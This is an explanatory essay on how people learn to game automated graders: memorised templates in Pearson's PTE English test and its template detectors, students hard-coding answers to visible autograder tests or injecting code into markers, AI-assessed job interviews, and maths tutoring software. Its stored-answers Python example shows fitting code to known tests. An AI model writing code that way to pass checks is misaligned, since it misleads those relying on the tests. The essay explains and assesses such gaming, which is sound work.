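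A good score on PTE, Pearson's English test, can decide where someone studies or lives. *Test Taker Perspectives* (Barrow, 2025) surveyed 663 people who had tried out a new version of the test for Pearson. Their most common reasons for wanting to take PTE were study (36 per cent) and permanent residence (34 per cent). Tutors, apps, video channels and social media groups offer test preparation, and some teach candidates to memorise most of an answer in advance.

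### What a template is

In the essay task, candidates write an argument of 200 to 300 words on a topic they have not seen before. A *template* is a memorised text with gaps for the topic. Hughes and Clesham reproduce one that begins "In this burgeoning epoch of science and technology". Another is a whole essay with only four gaps, and its fixed text is general praise of the topic's many advantages, with none specific to the topic.

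A templated answer can look relevant when someone reads it alone. An invented example is "Many people believe that ___ does more good than harm. Although critics raise valid concerns, its long-term benefits to society are hard to deny." This reads like the start of a relevant answer whether the gap is filled with "working from home", "nuclear power" or "free university education". The weakness only becomes obvious when the same sentences appear in many essays. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, describe this pattern among Pearson's human raters, who often give a candidate the benefit of the doubt the first time they see a template.

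Templates also suit software that scores essays by their features, because they typically contain advanced vocabulary, linking phrases, varied sentences and few errors. The BABEL essays that fooled e-rater were much the same. But templates make sense, so a check for nonsense will not catch them.

Candidates use templates for speaking too. In the Describe Image task, they look at a picture or chart for 25 seconds and then talk about it for 40. One popular template consists largely of "I can see" followed by a colour or a number, repeated several times. Some candidates choose the colours and numbers before the test and use them whatever the picture shows. Hughes and Clesham add that responses built this way do not score particularly well.

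Templates are hard to distinguish from ordinary preparation. Good essays contain stock phrases such as "on the contrary", and teachers are right to teach them. According to TOEFL Resources' *On topic templates other delights*, Pearson uses the term "topic templates" for the more objectionable practice of memorising a generic essay and plugging in a few words about the topic, as distinct from memorising common linking phrases.

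### From automatic zeros to human marking

Pearson's first defence was a rule that an answer scoring zero for content scores zero for everything else, however fluent it is. From 2009 the software applied this rule to answers that were completely off topic, unintelligible or not in English. This caught basic templates unrelated to the question, but later templates included the topic and were difficult for both the software and human raters to identify.

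In 2022 Pearson added a system that compares each answer with a collection of known templates. To build the collection for essays, software searched large numbers of candidates' answers for shared passages, and researchers then removed phrases that any essay might contain. The system gives each answer a "gaming score" from 0 to 1, and an answer above a set threshold automatically received zero. This is a heavy penalty, since the essay makes up about 31 per cent of the Writing score in the current test, according to Pearson's *Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*.

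Before using the software, Pearson checked it against human judgement. Two raters independently judged whether candidates had gamed the task in 2,000 randomly selected essays, and they agreed on 1,530. Of those, the software flagged 16 that neither rater had. The raters also agreed on 823 of 1,000 spoken answers, and the software flagged none that both had cleared.

Pearson then re-examined the 16 essays, found long passages from known templates in all of them, and concluded that the software had been right. This is plausible because raters cannot recognise a template they have never seen. But the reviewers knew that the software had flagged these essays, so their review is a weaker check than the original blind reading. The count of false alarms also leaves out the 470 essays and 177 spoken answers on which the raters disagreed, where an honest candidate would be most at risk of being wrongly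 flagged.

Pearson had set the automatic system to act only on strong evidence because raters often disagreed about borderline answers. In 2024, Pearson brought in human raters to mark the content of two speaking tasks, Describe Image and Retell Lecture, alongside the software. The raters see whether the system found significant, some, or little to no evidence of gaming. If a rater and the software disagree about the content score, a senior rater decides.

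To test the change, Pearson calculated speaking scores for 998 people under both the old and the new arrangements. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.95, which suggests that human marking made little difference to most people. The correlation shows little about the effect on template users, because a few of them could lose most of their marks without changing it much. The trial also did not fully reproduce the new arrangement, because the raters did not see the system's evidence of gaming.

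*More on templates and human raters*, from the English-test website TOEFL Resources, suggested that Pearson should use human raters for writing as well. Pearson began doing so in August 2025. According to its *PTE changes 2025*, software and humans now both mark content in seven of the 22 question types, including the essay, and a second human settles any disagreement. Pearson also added two speaking tasks, one on responding to an everyday situation and one on summarising a group discussion. A general-purpose template is probably less useful for summarising what particular people said, but Pearson's announcements give no figures for template use before and after the change.

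### How much the detector catches

Samant and colleagues, all at Pearson at the time of the research, describe a detector for templated essays in more detail. It divides known templates into shorter pieces, because candidates mix passages from several sources. It then searches the essay for close matches to those pieces and to the wording of the question, and counts the remaining words as "authentic". A statistical model uses the number and percentage of authentic words, along with similar counts, to estimate whether the essay is heavily templated.

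"Authentic" is therefore a proxy for original writing. It means that a passage matches nothing on Pearson's list, so a candidate who reproduces an unlisted template will appear to have written an original essay. The design's advantage is that Pearson can add new templates to the list without retraining the model.

Experts labelled 319 essays as showing little or no, some, or significant use of templates. The researchers built the model with 213 of these and tested it on the other 106.

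| Experts' label | Flagged by the software | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Significant use of templates | 32 | 23 |
| Some, little or none | 0 | 51 |

The software raised no false alarms, but it found only 32 of the 55 heavily templated essays, or 58 per cent. This was partly deliberate, since a lower threshold would catch more templates but put more honest candidates at risk of wrongly getting zero, which is a serious mistake. Some of the missed essays relied less heavily on templates than the flagged ones, and others used templates that were not on the list.

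Both results are uncertain because the sample was small. A detector that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of essays like the 51 in the second row would still have a reasonable chance of flagging none of them. The 58 per cent figure is also not the detection rate in the live test, where Pearson sets the threshold separately using recent answers and checks a sample of the flagged answers by hand.

The experts' labels are not a perfect standard either. In a separate exercise with 4,000 essays, two readings agreed on whether a template was present 77 per cent of the time. The kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was only 0.45. Samant and colleagues could not report the equivalent figures for the labels they used, because the original dataset had been lost as a result of Pearson's data-retention policy.

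### Candidates switched templates

After Pearson released the first version of this detector, the share of essays it flagged steadily declined. The researchers doubted that candidates had given up templates. They checked recent essays and social media and found that candidates had switched to new ones. Influencers and forum users were telling people that the "algorithm had changed". When Pearson updated its list and its model, the share of flagged essays jumped, then fell again until the next release. This cycle repeated over several months.

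A falling detection rate is easy to misread, because it combines two quantities:

share of essays flagged = share that use templates × share of those that the detector catches

Suppose that 20 per cent of candidates use templates and the detector catches 60 per cent of them, so it flags 12 per cent of all essays. If that share later falls to 6 per cent, half the template users may have stopped, or all of them may still be using templates, but ones that the detector catches only 30 per cent of the time.

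Pearson has interpreted declines in flagged tests in two ways. Rowlands presented one decline as a sign that the technology was improving candidates' behaviour in *Navigating the latest research, innovations and product developments in language testing*, a set of slides that predates the 2024 white paper. Samant and colleagues later investigated a similar decline and found new templates. The earlier decline may have had a different cause, but the number of flagged tests could not establish the cause. Outsiders cannot investigate further because Pearson removed the percentages and dates from the published graph.

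The decay also changes who has a reason to use a template. A candidate might get 4 marks out of 10 for an honest essay and 8 for an undetected templated one. If the detector catches 58 per cent of templated essays and gives them zero, a templated essay gets 0.42 × 8 = 3.4 marks on average, slightly less than the honest one. If a switch to new templates cuts the catch rate to 20 per cent, the average rises to 6.4 marks, and much better writers would also have a reason to use a template.

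Some templates may never reach Pearson's list. TOEFL Resources points out that some students pay well-known tutors high fees for personalised templates, which the tutors do not publish or reuse. Searching the web will not find these, and comparing candidates' essays will not help much if only one person uses each template. The cost presumably keeps the practice rare.

### Coaches began to recommend answering the question

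More encouragingly, Samant and colleagues also noticed that, since the first detectors, online videos have increasingly warned that a template alone will not earn a high score. The researchers sum up the new advice as "address the question and write correct English". The videos tell candidates to write about the actual question, fill the gaps with more than single words, and check that what they add is correct.

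Coaching firms have since moved further in this direction. E2Language's *PTE in 2026* says human review of content makes templates "even more obsolete", and Vision Language Experts' *PTE Templates* says the test now puts more weight on authenticity and relevance. These firms have an incentive to tell candidates that the old methods no longer work, since they can then sell lessons in new ones. But what they sell still matters, because a candidate who spends an evening practising how to answer unfamiliar questions is more likely to learn some English than one who spends it memorising an essay.

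This suggests that a better grader can redirect effort towards the skill, though the evidence is fairly weak. Samant and colleagues did not count the videos or measure what viewers did after watching them. Some of the advice is also about using templates more skilfully. Filling a gap with a correct clause instead of a single noun requires more knowledge of English, but most of the essay may still come from memory.

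### Learning a false rule about the scorer

Candidates who try to please a grader do not always know what it rewards. Besides the robotic speech and imitation British accents already mentioned, Hughes and Clesham describe candidates who repeat only part of a sentence because they believe a full answer gives them more chances to make mistakes. Others pad their answers to avoid silence, or speak unnaturally fast. Hughes and Clesham attribute this to coaching based on wrong assumptions about the software, and say these candidates do not intend to cheat.

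Some of the beliefs probably exaggerate something true. Speech-scoring software often measures pauses and words per minute. The owners of IELTS, a rival test, note that software can judge these much more easily than argument or implied meaning, though they have a commercial interest in the comparison. A hesitant speaker who learns to pause less may well score higher and be easier to listen to, but an already fluent speaker who follows the same advice might become harder to understand. Hughes and Clesham do not report how any of these habits affects scores, so it is unclear which are useless and which work up to a point.

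Candidates can't easily tell whether a habit raises their score, because PTE reports scores for whole skills, not for each answer, and many other things affect those scores. If a candidate adopts a flat, robotic voice and scores five points more on the next attempt, the voice will seem to have worked, even if the cause was a month of practice or an easier set of questions. The candidate may then recommend the voice to friends.

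Practice tests can also mislead candidates. The scoring guide for teachers records a belief that doing just two summary tasks is enough for a high Writing score, because someone got one that way in Pearson's scored practice test. Pearson replies that skipping questions distorts practice scores, and that the real test does not work that way.

More openness would help with this, but it would also help people who write templates. Zou, Zheng and Wang (2025), in *A Case Study of Washback and Test Preparation of the New Version*, recommend that Pearson make its scoring more transparent, while accepting that the company may have security reasons not to. Pearson keeps its scoring models secret and tries to correct misunderstandings through official guidance. In February 2026 it was still offering teachers a webinar that addressed myths about scoring (Hughes, 2026, *Understanding PTE Academic scoring*).

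Since September 2026 candidates have also had an official practice tool, which, according to Pearson (2026), gives immediate AI scores and feedback on every question. They can use the scores to check in a few minutes whether a belief about robotic speech holds for the practice scorer, and to look for real weaknesses in that scorer just as quickly.

New beliefs continue to appear. E2Language tells candidates that Pearson's updated software can flag "rhythmic monotony", the flat tone of someone reciting a script. Pearson's published descriptions of its detectors do not mention this. If the belief is false, it is fairly harmless, because it encourages people to speak naturally.

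### What preparation did for scores and for English

Pearson funded two interview studies of how candidates prepare. In *Drawing on repeat test takers to study test preparation practices*, Knoch, Huisman and colleagues (2020) interviewed 60 people who had recently taken PTE more than once. These candidates changed how they prepared in response to their previous results. They improved significantly in speaking more often than in any other skill, and some of the methods they used to prepare for the speaking section had nothing to do with speaking English well.

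Zou and colleagues report that many candidates worked on fluency and pronunciation, often because a coach or a high-scoring friend had told them that faster speech would raise their scores. Many also practised by talking to voice-recognition systems such as Google's, to try to understand how machine scoring works. This practice was aimed at the grader, but it may also have helped them speak more clearly, since a person whom software cannot understand may be hard for people to understand too.

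The evidence that these methods raised scores is weak. People usually retake a test after a disappointing result, and some would do better the next time by luck alone. Luck does not easily explain why speaking improved most, unless speaking scores vary more from one sitting to the next. But candidates combined several methods, and the study did not assign methods to them, so it cannot separate the effect of faster speech from that of ordinary practice.

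Zou and colleagues interviewed ten Chinese candidates applying to British universities. Half had taken preparation classes, which supplied strategies, past questions and some templates. Those who had taken the classes thought they helped more with scores than with English. Candidates reported raising their speaking scores by changing their voice quality or talking without pauses. One said that "you can score really high in speaking" without having very strong speaking skills. For the other three skills, the improvements they described were more closely connected to learning the language. The candidates expected their listening and speaking practice to help in class discussions, but did not think the test had prepared them much for academic reading and writing.

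These are the recollections and expectations of ten people whose English Zou and colleagues did not test. They also describe an earlier study that followed 25 undergraduates at a commercial preparation centre in Beijing and found small gains in listening and writing between two PTE sittings about six months apart. Those gains were measured on the same test the students had been preparing for.

The nearest thing to an independent measure is a study in which 1,522 people took both PTE and IELTS, which uses a human examiner for its speaking test. Pearson (2025) used the results to match scores on the two tests. An IELTS score of 7.0 corresponds to 58–63 on PTE for listening, but to 76–82 for speaking. These figures depend on how both tests distribute their marks, and a 7.0 in IELTS may be harder to get for speaking than for listening. The gap therefore doesn't establish that PTE's software marks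 speaking leniently or that coaching has inflated speaking scores.

The study could provide more evidence about coaching if Pearson compared candidates who had used templates with those who had not. If the template users' PTE scores were unusually high for their IELTS scores, that would suggest that they had learned the grader. This comparison would still be imperfect, because candidates can use memorised essays in IELTS too.

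Australia changed its visa requirements on 7 August 2025, the day the new version of PTE began. "Competent" English had required 50 in each skill. It now requires 47 in listening, 48 in reading, 51 in writing and 54 in speaking, according to Peak Migration's *New English language tests approved for student and skilled visas*. Each number is the lowest score that Pearson's study matched to an IELTS score of 6.0. Raising the speaking requirement can correct for speaking scores that run high on average, whatever the cause. But if coaching is part of the cause, candidates who never learned the tricks must also meet the higher requirement. None of these studies measured how well coached or uncoached candidates speak English after arriving in Australia.

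## Programmers marked by software in courses and job interviews

Programming courses leave a better record of how people work towards a score than language tests do. The marking software can store every version of a program that a student submits, with the time and the mark, so researchers can follow the student from the first attempt to the last. Employers use similar software to screen programmers, and some now have an AI conduct or score job interviews.

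### How software marks a program

An automatic marker runs a program on a set of inputs and compares the results with the correct answers. Each input and its correct answer form a *test case*. The mark is often the share of test cases that the program passes, though some courses report only "correct" or "incorrect". Teachers may show students a few of the test cases and hide the rest.

Suppose students have to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and they can see three of the tests. One student submits this Python program, which remembers the largest number so far, starting from zero:

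```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

Another student gives up on the problem and stores the answers to the visible tests:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 7, 2]: return 7
    if numbers == [10, 4]: return 10
    return 5
```

| Input | Correct answer | First program | Stored answers |
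|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 7, 2] (visible) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| [10, 4] (visible) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| [5] (visible) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| [6, 8] (hidden) | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| [−4, −9] (hidden) | −4 | 0 | 5 |

Both programs pass every visible test. The first student nearly solved the problem but forgot about lists of only negative numbers. The second student fitted the code to those tests, so it fails on almost any new list.

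A third student might work by trial and error, changing a line, resubmitting and checking the mark. After failing a hidden test, the student might start the search from −1 instead of 0, and then from −10. The last version passes all five tests but gives the wrong answer for [−40, −90], and the student may not know why it passed.

Fitting code to known tests is gaming, because it bypasses the problem. Trial and error is harder to classify, because professional programmers do some of it too, and a student who begins by guessing may end up understanding the problem. Hidden tests catch code that stores the expected answers, but they do less about guessing, since the student still sees whether each guess worked.

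A program can also give the right output every time and still reflect a misunderstanding. Silva, Caceffo and Azevedo (2023), in *When Test Cases Are Not Enough*, studied misconceptions in beginners' code that had passed its tests. Their results suggested that some students had not fully understood the concepts, while others had paid too little attention to their code because correct output was their main goal. Any marker that checks only output cannot detect these problems, and students who stop working once the tests pass will not get better at avoiding them.

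### Students who fitted code to the tests

In *Do Students Need Detailed Feedback on Programming Exercises*, Kyrilov and Noelle (2016) examined the work of 61 students on a C++ course. The marking software reported only "correct" or "incorrect", and students could resubmit as often as they liked. One exercise asked for a program that counts the words in a text file, and came with an example file. Of the 82 incorrect submissions, eight simply printed the right answer for the example. Six of the 73 incorrect submissions to a similar exercise did the same.

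The marker rejected all of these programs, presumably because it also tested them on other files. Some may not have been attempts to fool it, because beginners can misread a task. In an easier exercise on the area of a circle, a few submissions used a fixed radius instead of reading one from the user.

On average, 50 students attempted each exercise. Of these, 24 were right first time, 18 corrected their programs, two gave up, and six submitted a program identical to another student's. Copying is unauthorised help and does not involve learning the grader, since it teaches the student nothing about what the marker rewards. The count of six is rough, because two students can write the same short program independently, and a careful copier can rename the variables.

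Kratzke's *Smart Like a Fox*, a case study of two first-semester courses with more than 190 students and 3,300 submissions, describes more elaborate tricks. Kratzke looked through the version histories of suspect submissions and found four kinds of trick, including overfitting, in which the code fits the marker's tests but not the general problem, and injection, in which the submission contains code meant to interfere with the marking.

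This is direct evidence that some beginners learn the grader, and can do so within a term. It does not show what those students could program without the tricks. A student who can work out how to interfere with a marking system may well be able to write the assigned program too.

### Frequent resubmission can mean that students are stuck

Teachers often see a long run of quick resubmissions as an attempt to exploit the marker. Hao, Wilson and colleagues (2019) tested another explanation in *Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments*. They gave different feedback to three lab groups, 46 students in all, in a second programming course. All the groups could resubmit freely. The table gives their average marks out of 100.

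| Feedback after each submission | Assignment 1 | Assignment 2 | Assignment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each test checked, and whether it failed | 70 | 64 | 80 |
| The same, plus expected and actual output | 95 | 86 | 84 |
| The same, plus hints on common mistakes | 95 | 94 | 92 |

Students with the least feedback submitted most often, especially in the last days before a deadline. They also got the lowest marks, so if they were trying to exploit the marker, it wasn't working. Hao and colleagues think these students were more likely stuck, and kept submitting because they had no other way to tell whether they were on the right track. The researchers still conclude that sparse feedback "may stimulate system gaming behavior".

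The higher marks in the other two groups are not clear evidence of more learning. Students who can see the expected output can find their mistakes more easily, but they can also write code only to produce that output. The experiment did not include a later task without feedback, which would have helped to distinguish learning from matching the output.

*Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts*, a 2025 study of 199 students on a Python course at five American community colleges, has the same limitation. Students who checked the auto-grader's feedback between two submissions were more likely to improve their score on the second. The feedback may have helped, or more diligent students may have been more likely to check it. Either way, the improvement was on the same assignment, and the study did not cover programming style or program efficiency.

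### A penalty for making the program worse

Teachers of a third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia complained that their students worked by trial and error. The students changed a little code, submitted it and let the marking software find the faults, although the course was supposed to teach them to test their own work. "Ultimately, they are learning the grader, not learning the concepts", wrote Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues (2021) in *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY*.

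As a remedy, the teachers imposed a permanent penalty whenever a new submission scored lower than the one before. The penalty was half the drop, so a pair of students whose score fell from 89 to 87 could get at most 99 for the assignment. The teachers forgave each pair's worst drop. They compared the first large assignment of the term that had penalties to the same assignment in the previous term.

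| Result | No penalty (163 pairs) | Penalty (137 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average submissions per pair | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Pairs whose mark fell at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median mark | 97% | 96% |
| Average mark | 92% | 82% |

Students clearly changed how they used the marker. Submissions fell by almost half, even though the teachers had also removed a 12-hour wait between requests for a mark, which should have encouraged more. In a survey with 241 replies, 163 students said they had become more cautious and 83 said they had done more of their own testing. One wrote that in earlier courses they would "just make changes and test using the autograder".

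However, students' reliance on the marker may have changed less than the fall in submissions suggests. In the earlier term, every upload counted as a submission, even when partners were only sharing code, and students saw their main score only if they asked for it. Once uploads could lose students marks, partners had a reason to share unfinished work some other way.

The average mark fell by ten points, though the median hardly moved, so the fall came mainly from pairs at the lower end. The penalties averaged only about 1.5 points, so they cannot explain most of the fall. Baniassad and colleagues conjecture that marks in earlier terms had been inflated because students could keep submitting without risk, and that the new marks measured skill more accurately. The penalty could also have stopped some students from handing in better work.

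Some evidence supports that second explanation. One otherwise strong team did badly because it hesitated to submit and missed the deadline. Twelve others stopped at 90 to 95 per cent because they thought a penalty was too likely. A pair with 95 can gain at most five points by submitting again. If a mistake would reduce the mark to 75, the penalty would be ten points, so trying again is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above two-thirds.

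But these twelve teams' marks had never dropped, and the teachers would have forgiven the first drop, so the teams could have tried again at no risk. Like the PTE candidates who spoke in robotic voices, they had adapted to a rule that the grader did not apply to them.

The study has no independent measure of testing skill. Many students did not upload the tests they wrote, so the teachers could not judge whether the tests had improved. The study also compared two different terms rather than randomly chosen groups. The results support the claim that the penalty reduced trial and error, but they don't show whether students became better at testing software.

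### Submission limits and delayed feedback

A later study at the same university, *Evaluation of Submission Limits and Regression Penalties to Improve Student Behavior* (2023), compared this penalty with a limit on the number of submissions. It covered 224 students in a database course, where software marked database design diagrams instead of code. In one term's midterm exam, students were randomly assigned either a limited number of submissions or unlimited submissions with a penalty for lower scores.

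Both policies reduced trial-and-error guessing and hasty resubmission, by up to 85 per cent. Every student in the randomised midterm had one of the two restrictions, so the experiment can compare the policies fairly, but the comparison with unrestricted submission relies on a different class in another term. Students generally preferred the limit. The study also reports better educational outcomes, which is encouraging, but doing well in an exam that still gives feedback doesn't show that students could do well without the marker.

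Another course used a stricter rule, counting only the first submission towards the grade, though students could resubmit for feedback. According to *Teaching Python programming with automatic assessment and feedback provision* (2015), 314 of the 423 students who handed in one such assignment submitted it only once. On a voluntary exercise in the same course, only 92 of 316 stopped after one submission. The rule gives students little reason to guess, but it also seems to have discouraged them from using feedback to correct mistakes. The two exercises had different students and purposes, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

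Teachers can also delay the feedback. *A Comparison of Immediate and Scheduled Feedback in Introductory Programming Projects* (Leinonen, Denny and Whalley, 2022) compares two years of a first-year course in C. In 2019, 952 students received feedback only at two optional early deadlines. In 2020, 918 students received it immediately during the last five days, with a 10 per cent penalty for each submission after the second on any task. Average project marks were nearly the same, at 86.8 per cent in 2019 and 88.7 per cent in 2020.

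The scheduled deadlines may have helped weaker students, but the evidence is not strong. Among the 85 students in 2019 who had failed the first half of the course, those who submitted by the first early deadline averaged 72.7 per cent on the project, while those who submitted only at the end averaged 40.2 per cent. Students who start early are often better organised or prepared, so feedback may account for only part of this gap. The projects also differed between the two years, and the pandemic disrupted teaching in 2020. A single mark for the finished project also doesn't measure how much students would have managed alone.

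### What students can do in an exam

An experiment at Indiana University did compare students on later work. Leite and Blanco (2020), in *Effects of Human vs. Automatic Feedback on Students’ Understanding of AI Concepts*, randomly divided a class of 90 into two groups. Software marked one group's programming assignments and reported which steps of the method were missing. For the other group, teaching assistants added comments on the exact code at fault and on style. All the students took quizzes and two exams, which included some questions on applying the methods from their assignments to new problems.

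| Result out of 100 | Software only | Software and human comments | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 88.6 | 88.5 | .97 |
| Exam 1 | 71.8 | 75.1 | .35 |
| Exam 2 | 80.2 | 84.4 | .27 |

To be fair to the students, the instructors had made sure that the two groups' marks for the programming assignments were distributed almost identically, so the equal homework marks were partly a result of the design. The exam differences could easily be due to chance. The results therefore don't show that the homework marks missed a difference in understanding that the exams revealed.

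Leite and Blanco nevertheless conclude that human comments seem to improve understanding. They point out that far more students in the group that received human comments got an A, but they noticed this only after seeing the results. On the team projects, the groups got nearly the same marks for code style, even though only one group had received comments on style. The study is too small to rule out a useful benefit from human comments. Every group also had automatic marking, so the study cannot show whether the software helped or harmed anyone.

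Newer courses use language models to explain mistakes, but researchers still tend to measure the submitted work. *It's Complicated* (2026), a study of such feedback in a live course, recorded whether students' programs were correct, how many attempts they made and how long they took. It acknowledges that these measure performance, not learning or understanding. An analysis of the final project partly tested later performance. But in two of the course's periods, students chose whether to turn the feedback on, so differences in motivation or earlier difficulty could explain the results.

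Students can learn from immediate feedback without becoming dependent on it. Someone who sees why a program failed on negative numbers may remember to check for them next time. To measure this, a teacher could give students a new problem without access to the marker and ask them to write tests as well as a solution. The stored-answers program above would get no credit on the new problem, and a student who had found the right starting value by guessing would have to explain it.

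### Coding tests for jobs

Automated coding tests for job applicants work much like marked assignments. Candidates solve set problems within a time limit, and software counts the test cases their programs pass. The result can decide who gets an interview, so candidates have good reason to practise.

What programmers learn from published questions depends on how they practise. Someone who works through many searching and sorting problems may learn to recognise which method suits which problem, which is a real skill even if the job requires little of it. Memorising the solution to a leaked question won't help a candidate when the question changes. An employer could tell these candidates apart by altering the question or asking why the solution works.

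A candidate who secretly has a friend or an AI write the answer during the test has learned neither how to program nor how to pass the test. Supervision, such as an in-person interview, can prevent this, but it would not stop a candidate from reproducing a memorised solution.

Employers cannot easily tell from their own records whether a coding score predicts success in the job. A company that hires only people who score above 90 can compare employees who scored 92 and 98, but it never sees how candidates who scored 60 would have performed. If scores and performance are only weakly related among its staff, the test may be poor, or the staff's scores may be too similar to show a relationship. To find out, the company would have to hire some people regardless of their scores and have managers who do not know the scores assess their work.

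AI tools have made it harder to choose a test. In a 2026 survey by CoderPad, which sells interview software, 34 per cent of hiring leaders said they did not allow AI in interviews and assessments. Demir (2026) cites this figure in *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration* but cautions that it comes from a vendor. Demir argues that such bans should end because, if engineers work with AI every day, a test without it leaves out part of the job. Interviewers should instead look at how candidates check generated code, find its faults and take responsibility for it, according to Demir.

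Some employers have already changed their interviews. According to Seldo's *A proposal* (2026), the design company Canva replaced a round on computer science fundamentals with a compulsory AI-assisted round in 2025, and Meta replaced one of its two onsite coding rounds. In *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)* (November 2026), the trading firm Jane Street says that most of its engineers now use language models daily.

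In October 2026, Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had stopped giving coding interviews. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) reports that he stopped because Anthropic's own model does better than most applicants. The decision applied to his team, and Seldo points out that many reports wrongly presented it as company policy.

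If a candidate can have an AI write a program that passes every test, interviewers learn little about the candidate from the number of tests passed. They have to judge something else, such as whether the candidate noticed that the request was ambiguous. Seldo proposes having one language model play a customer while the candidate builds the product with another, to see who works out what the customer needs. Candidates could rehearse for that too, and might learn either to ask customers better questions or just which questions make that particular model reveal its requirements.

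### Candidates who believe an AI is judging them

Some employers also use AI to assess asynchronous interviews, in which applicants submit their answers online without speaking to an interviewer. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) write in *A Brave New World of Hiring* that AI now commonly assesses such answers. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that these systems may reward a communication style unrelated to job performance. Language models that penalise informal essays, as described earlier, could also penalise informal interview answers.

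Candidates can change their behaviour before they know anything about the scoring. In research published in PNAS in 2025, Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse found that people who thought an AI would assess them tried to appear more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse works, the researchers' explanation is that people believe AI values analytical qualities most. A later summary, *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse, 2026), reports more than 13,000 participants in total and adds that applicants also played down empathy and creativity.

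These people acted on a general belief about machines, which may be wrong for any particular system. They had not practised against a grader or learned from its scores. An applicant for a nursing job who hides her empathy hurts her chances if the AI gives points for empathy. If the AI favours analytical answers, the same behaviour raises her score without making her better at analysis.

The University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* warns that employers could end up favouring people who present themselves in an AI-friendly way over those best suited to the job. That would happen only if the scoring system, or the people who read its results, rewarded the analytical style, which the finding about self-presentation does not establish. The finding does establish a problem with validation, because a model fitted to answers given to human interviewers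 may receive different answers once applicants know that software is assessing them.

Telling applicants about the AI could strengthen the effect. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require organisations to disclose their use of AI in important decisions, according to an article by the same researchers reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership. Applicants have a good claim to that information. An employer could reduce the guesswork by also telling them which qualities it wants, although some applicants would then try to imitate those qualities instead.

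### Interviews that an AI conducts

In the largest experiment on AI interviews, the AI asked the questions but people did the grading. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer-service posts in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a spoken interview with an AI, an interview with a human recruiter, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters assessed the interview and used it, along with a standardised test, to decide whom to hire.

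The firm received 70,884 applications, and the main comparison covers the 53,660 that were randomly assigned directly to an AI or a human interviewer. In the AI group, 12 per cent more applicants received job offers, 18 per cent more started work, and 17 per cent more were still in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI group would do worse.

The retention figure counts all applicants, not only those who started work. If 100 people in the human-interview group started and 80 were still there after 30 days, then in an AI-interview group with the same number of applicants, about 118 would have started and 94 would have stayed. About 80 per cent of those who started would have stayed in both groups, so the people hired after AI interviews were about as likely to stay as the others, and there were more of them.

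This is a useful check on the interviews, because if the AI had merely made weak applicants sound better, we would expect the additional recruits to leave or lose their jobs sooner. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, a discussion of the paper, adds that dismissals did not differ significantly between the groups. But staying for a month is a low standard, and neither measure shows how well people dealt with customers.

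Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, from Jabarian's university, attributes the result to the AI's ability to bring out information that matters for hiring. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the material from AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, and closer reading could also have improved their decisions. About 7 per cent of the AI interviews had technical faults, which makes the overall advantage more impressive.

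Applicants in this experiment had little opportunity to learn an AI grader, because the AI did not decide what counted as a good answer. The jobs also mostly involved talking to strangers, so the interview tested the work fairly directly. Neither condition holds when software scores a programmer's recorded answers. CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* (September 2026) reported that the US government was about to use AI in interviews for some of its job applicants. What those applicants learn to do will depend partly on whether the AI only asks the questions or also marks the answers.

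## Pupils who game maths tutoring software

Resubmitting code until the tests pass has a close counterpart in school maths. Tutoring programs mark every step of a problem, and pupils can try again at once or ask for help. Some pupils use these features to get through the exercises without doing the reasoning. Baker's *Gaming the System* traces the first report of this behaviour to 1973, when pupils worked at teletype machines. Several later studies both recorded how often pupils gamed the software and tested their maths separately, which few of the programming studies did.

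### How a tutor marks steps and estimates mastery

In Cognitive Tutor, a family of programs that began at Carnegie Mellon University, a pupil drawing a scatterplot has to choose the variables, set a scale for each axis and plot the points. The program marks each entry immediately. A pupil who is stuck can ask for increasingly specific hints, the last of which, the *bottom-out hint*, gives the answer. ASSISTments, an online homework system, offers similar help, and pupils cannot move on until they enter the right answer.

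The software also estimates whether a pupil has learned each skill, so that it can choose suitable problems. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, describe a standard method, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing. It uses four probabilities for each skill: that the pupil knew it at the start, that the pupil learns it during an attempt, that a pupil who knows it slips and answers wrongly, and that a pupil who doesn't know it guesses correctly. If p is the current probability that the pupil knows the skill, a correct answer raises it to:

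q = p(1 − slip) / [p(1 − slip) + (1 − p) × guess]

The model then allows for learning during the attempt:

new p = q + (1 − q) × learn

Suppose p is 30 per cent, and the probabilities of slipping, guessing and learning are 10, 20 and 10 per cent. One correct answer raises p to 69 per cent, a second to 92 and a third to 98. If the first answer is wrong, p falls to about 15 per cent.

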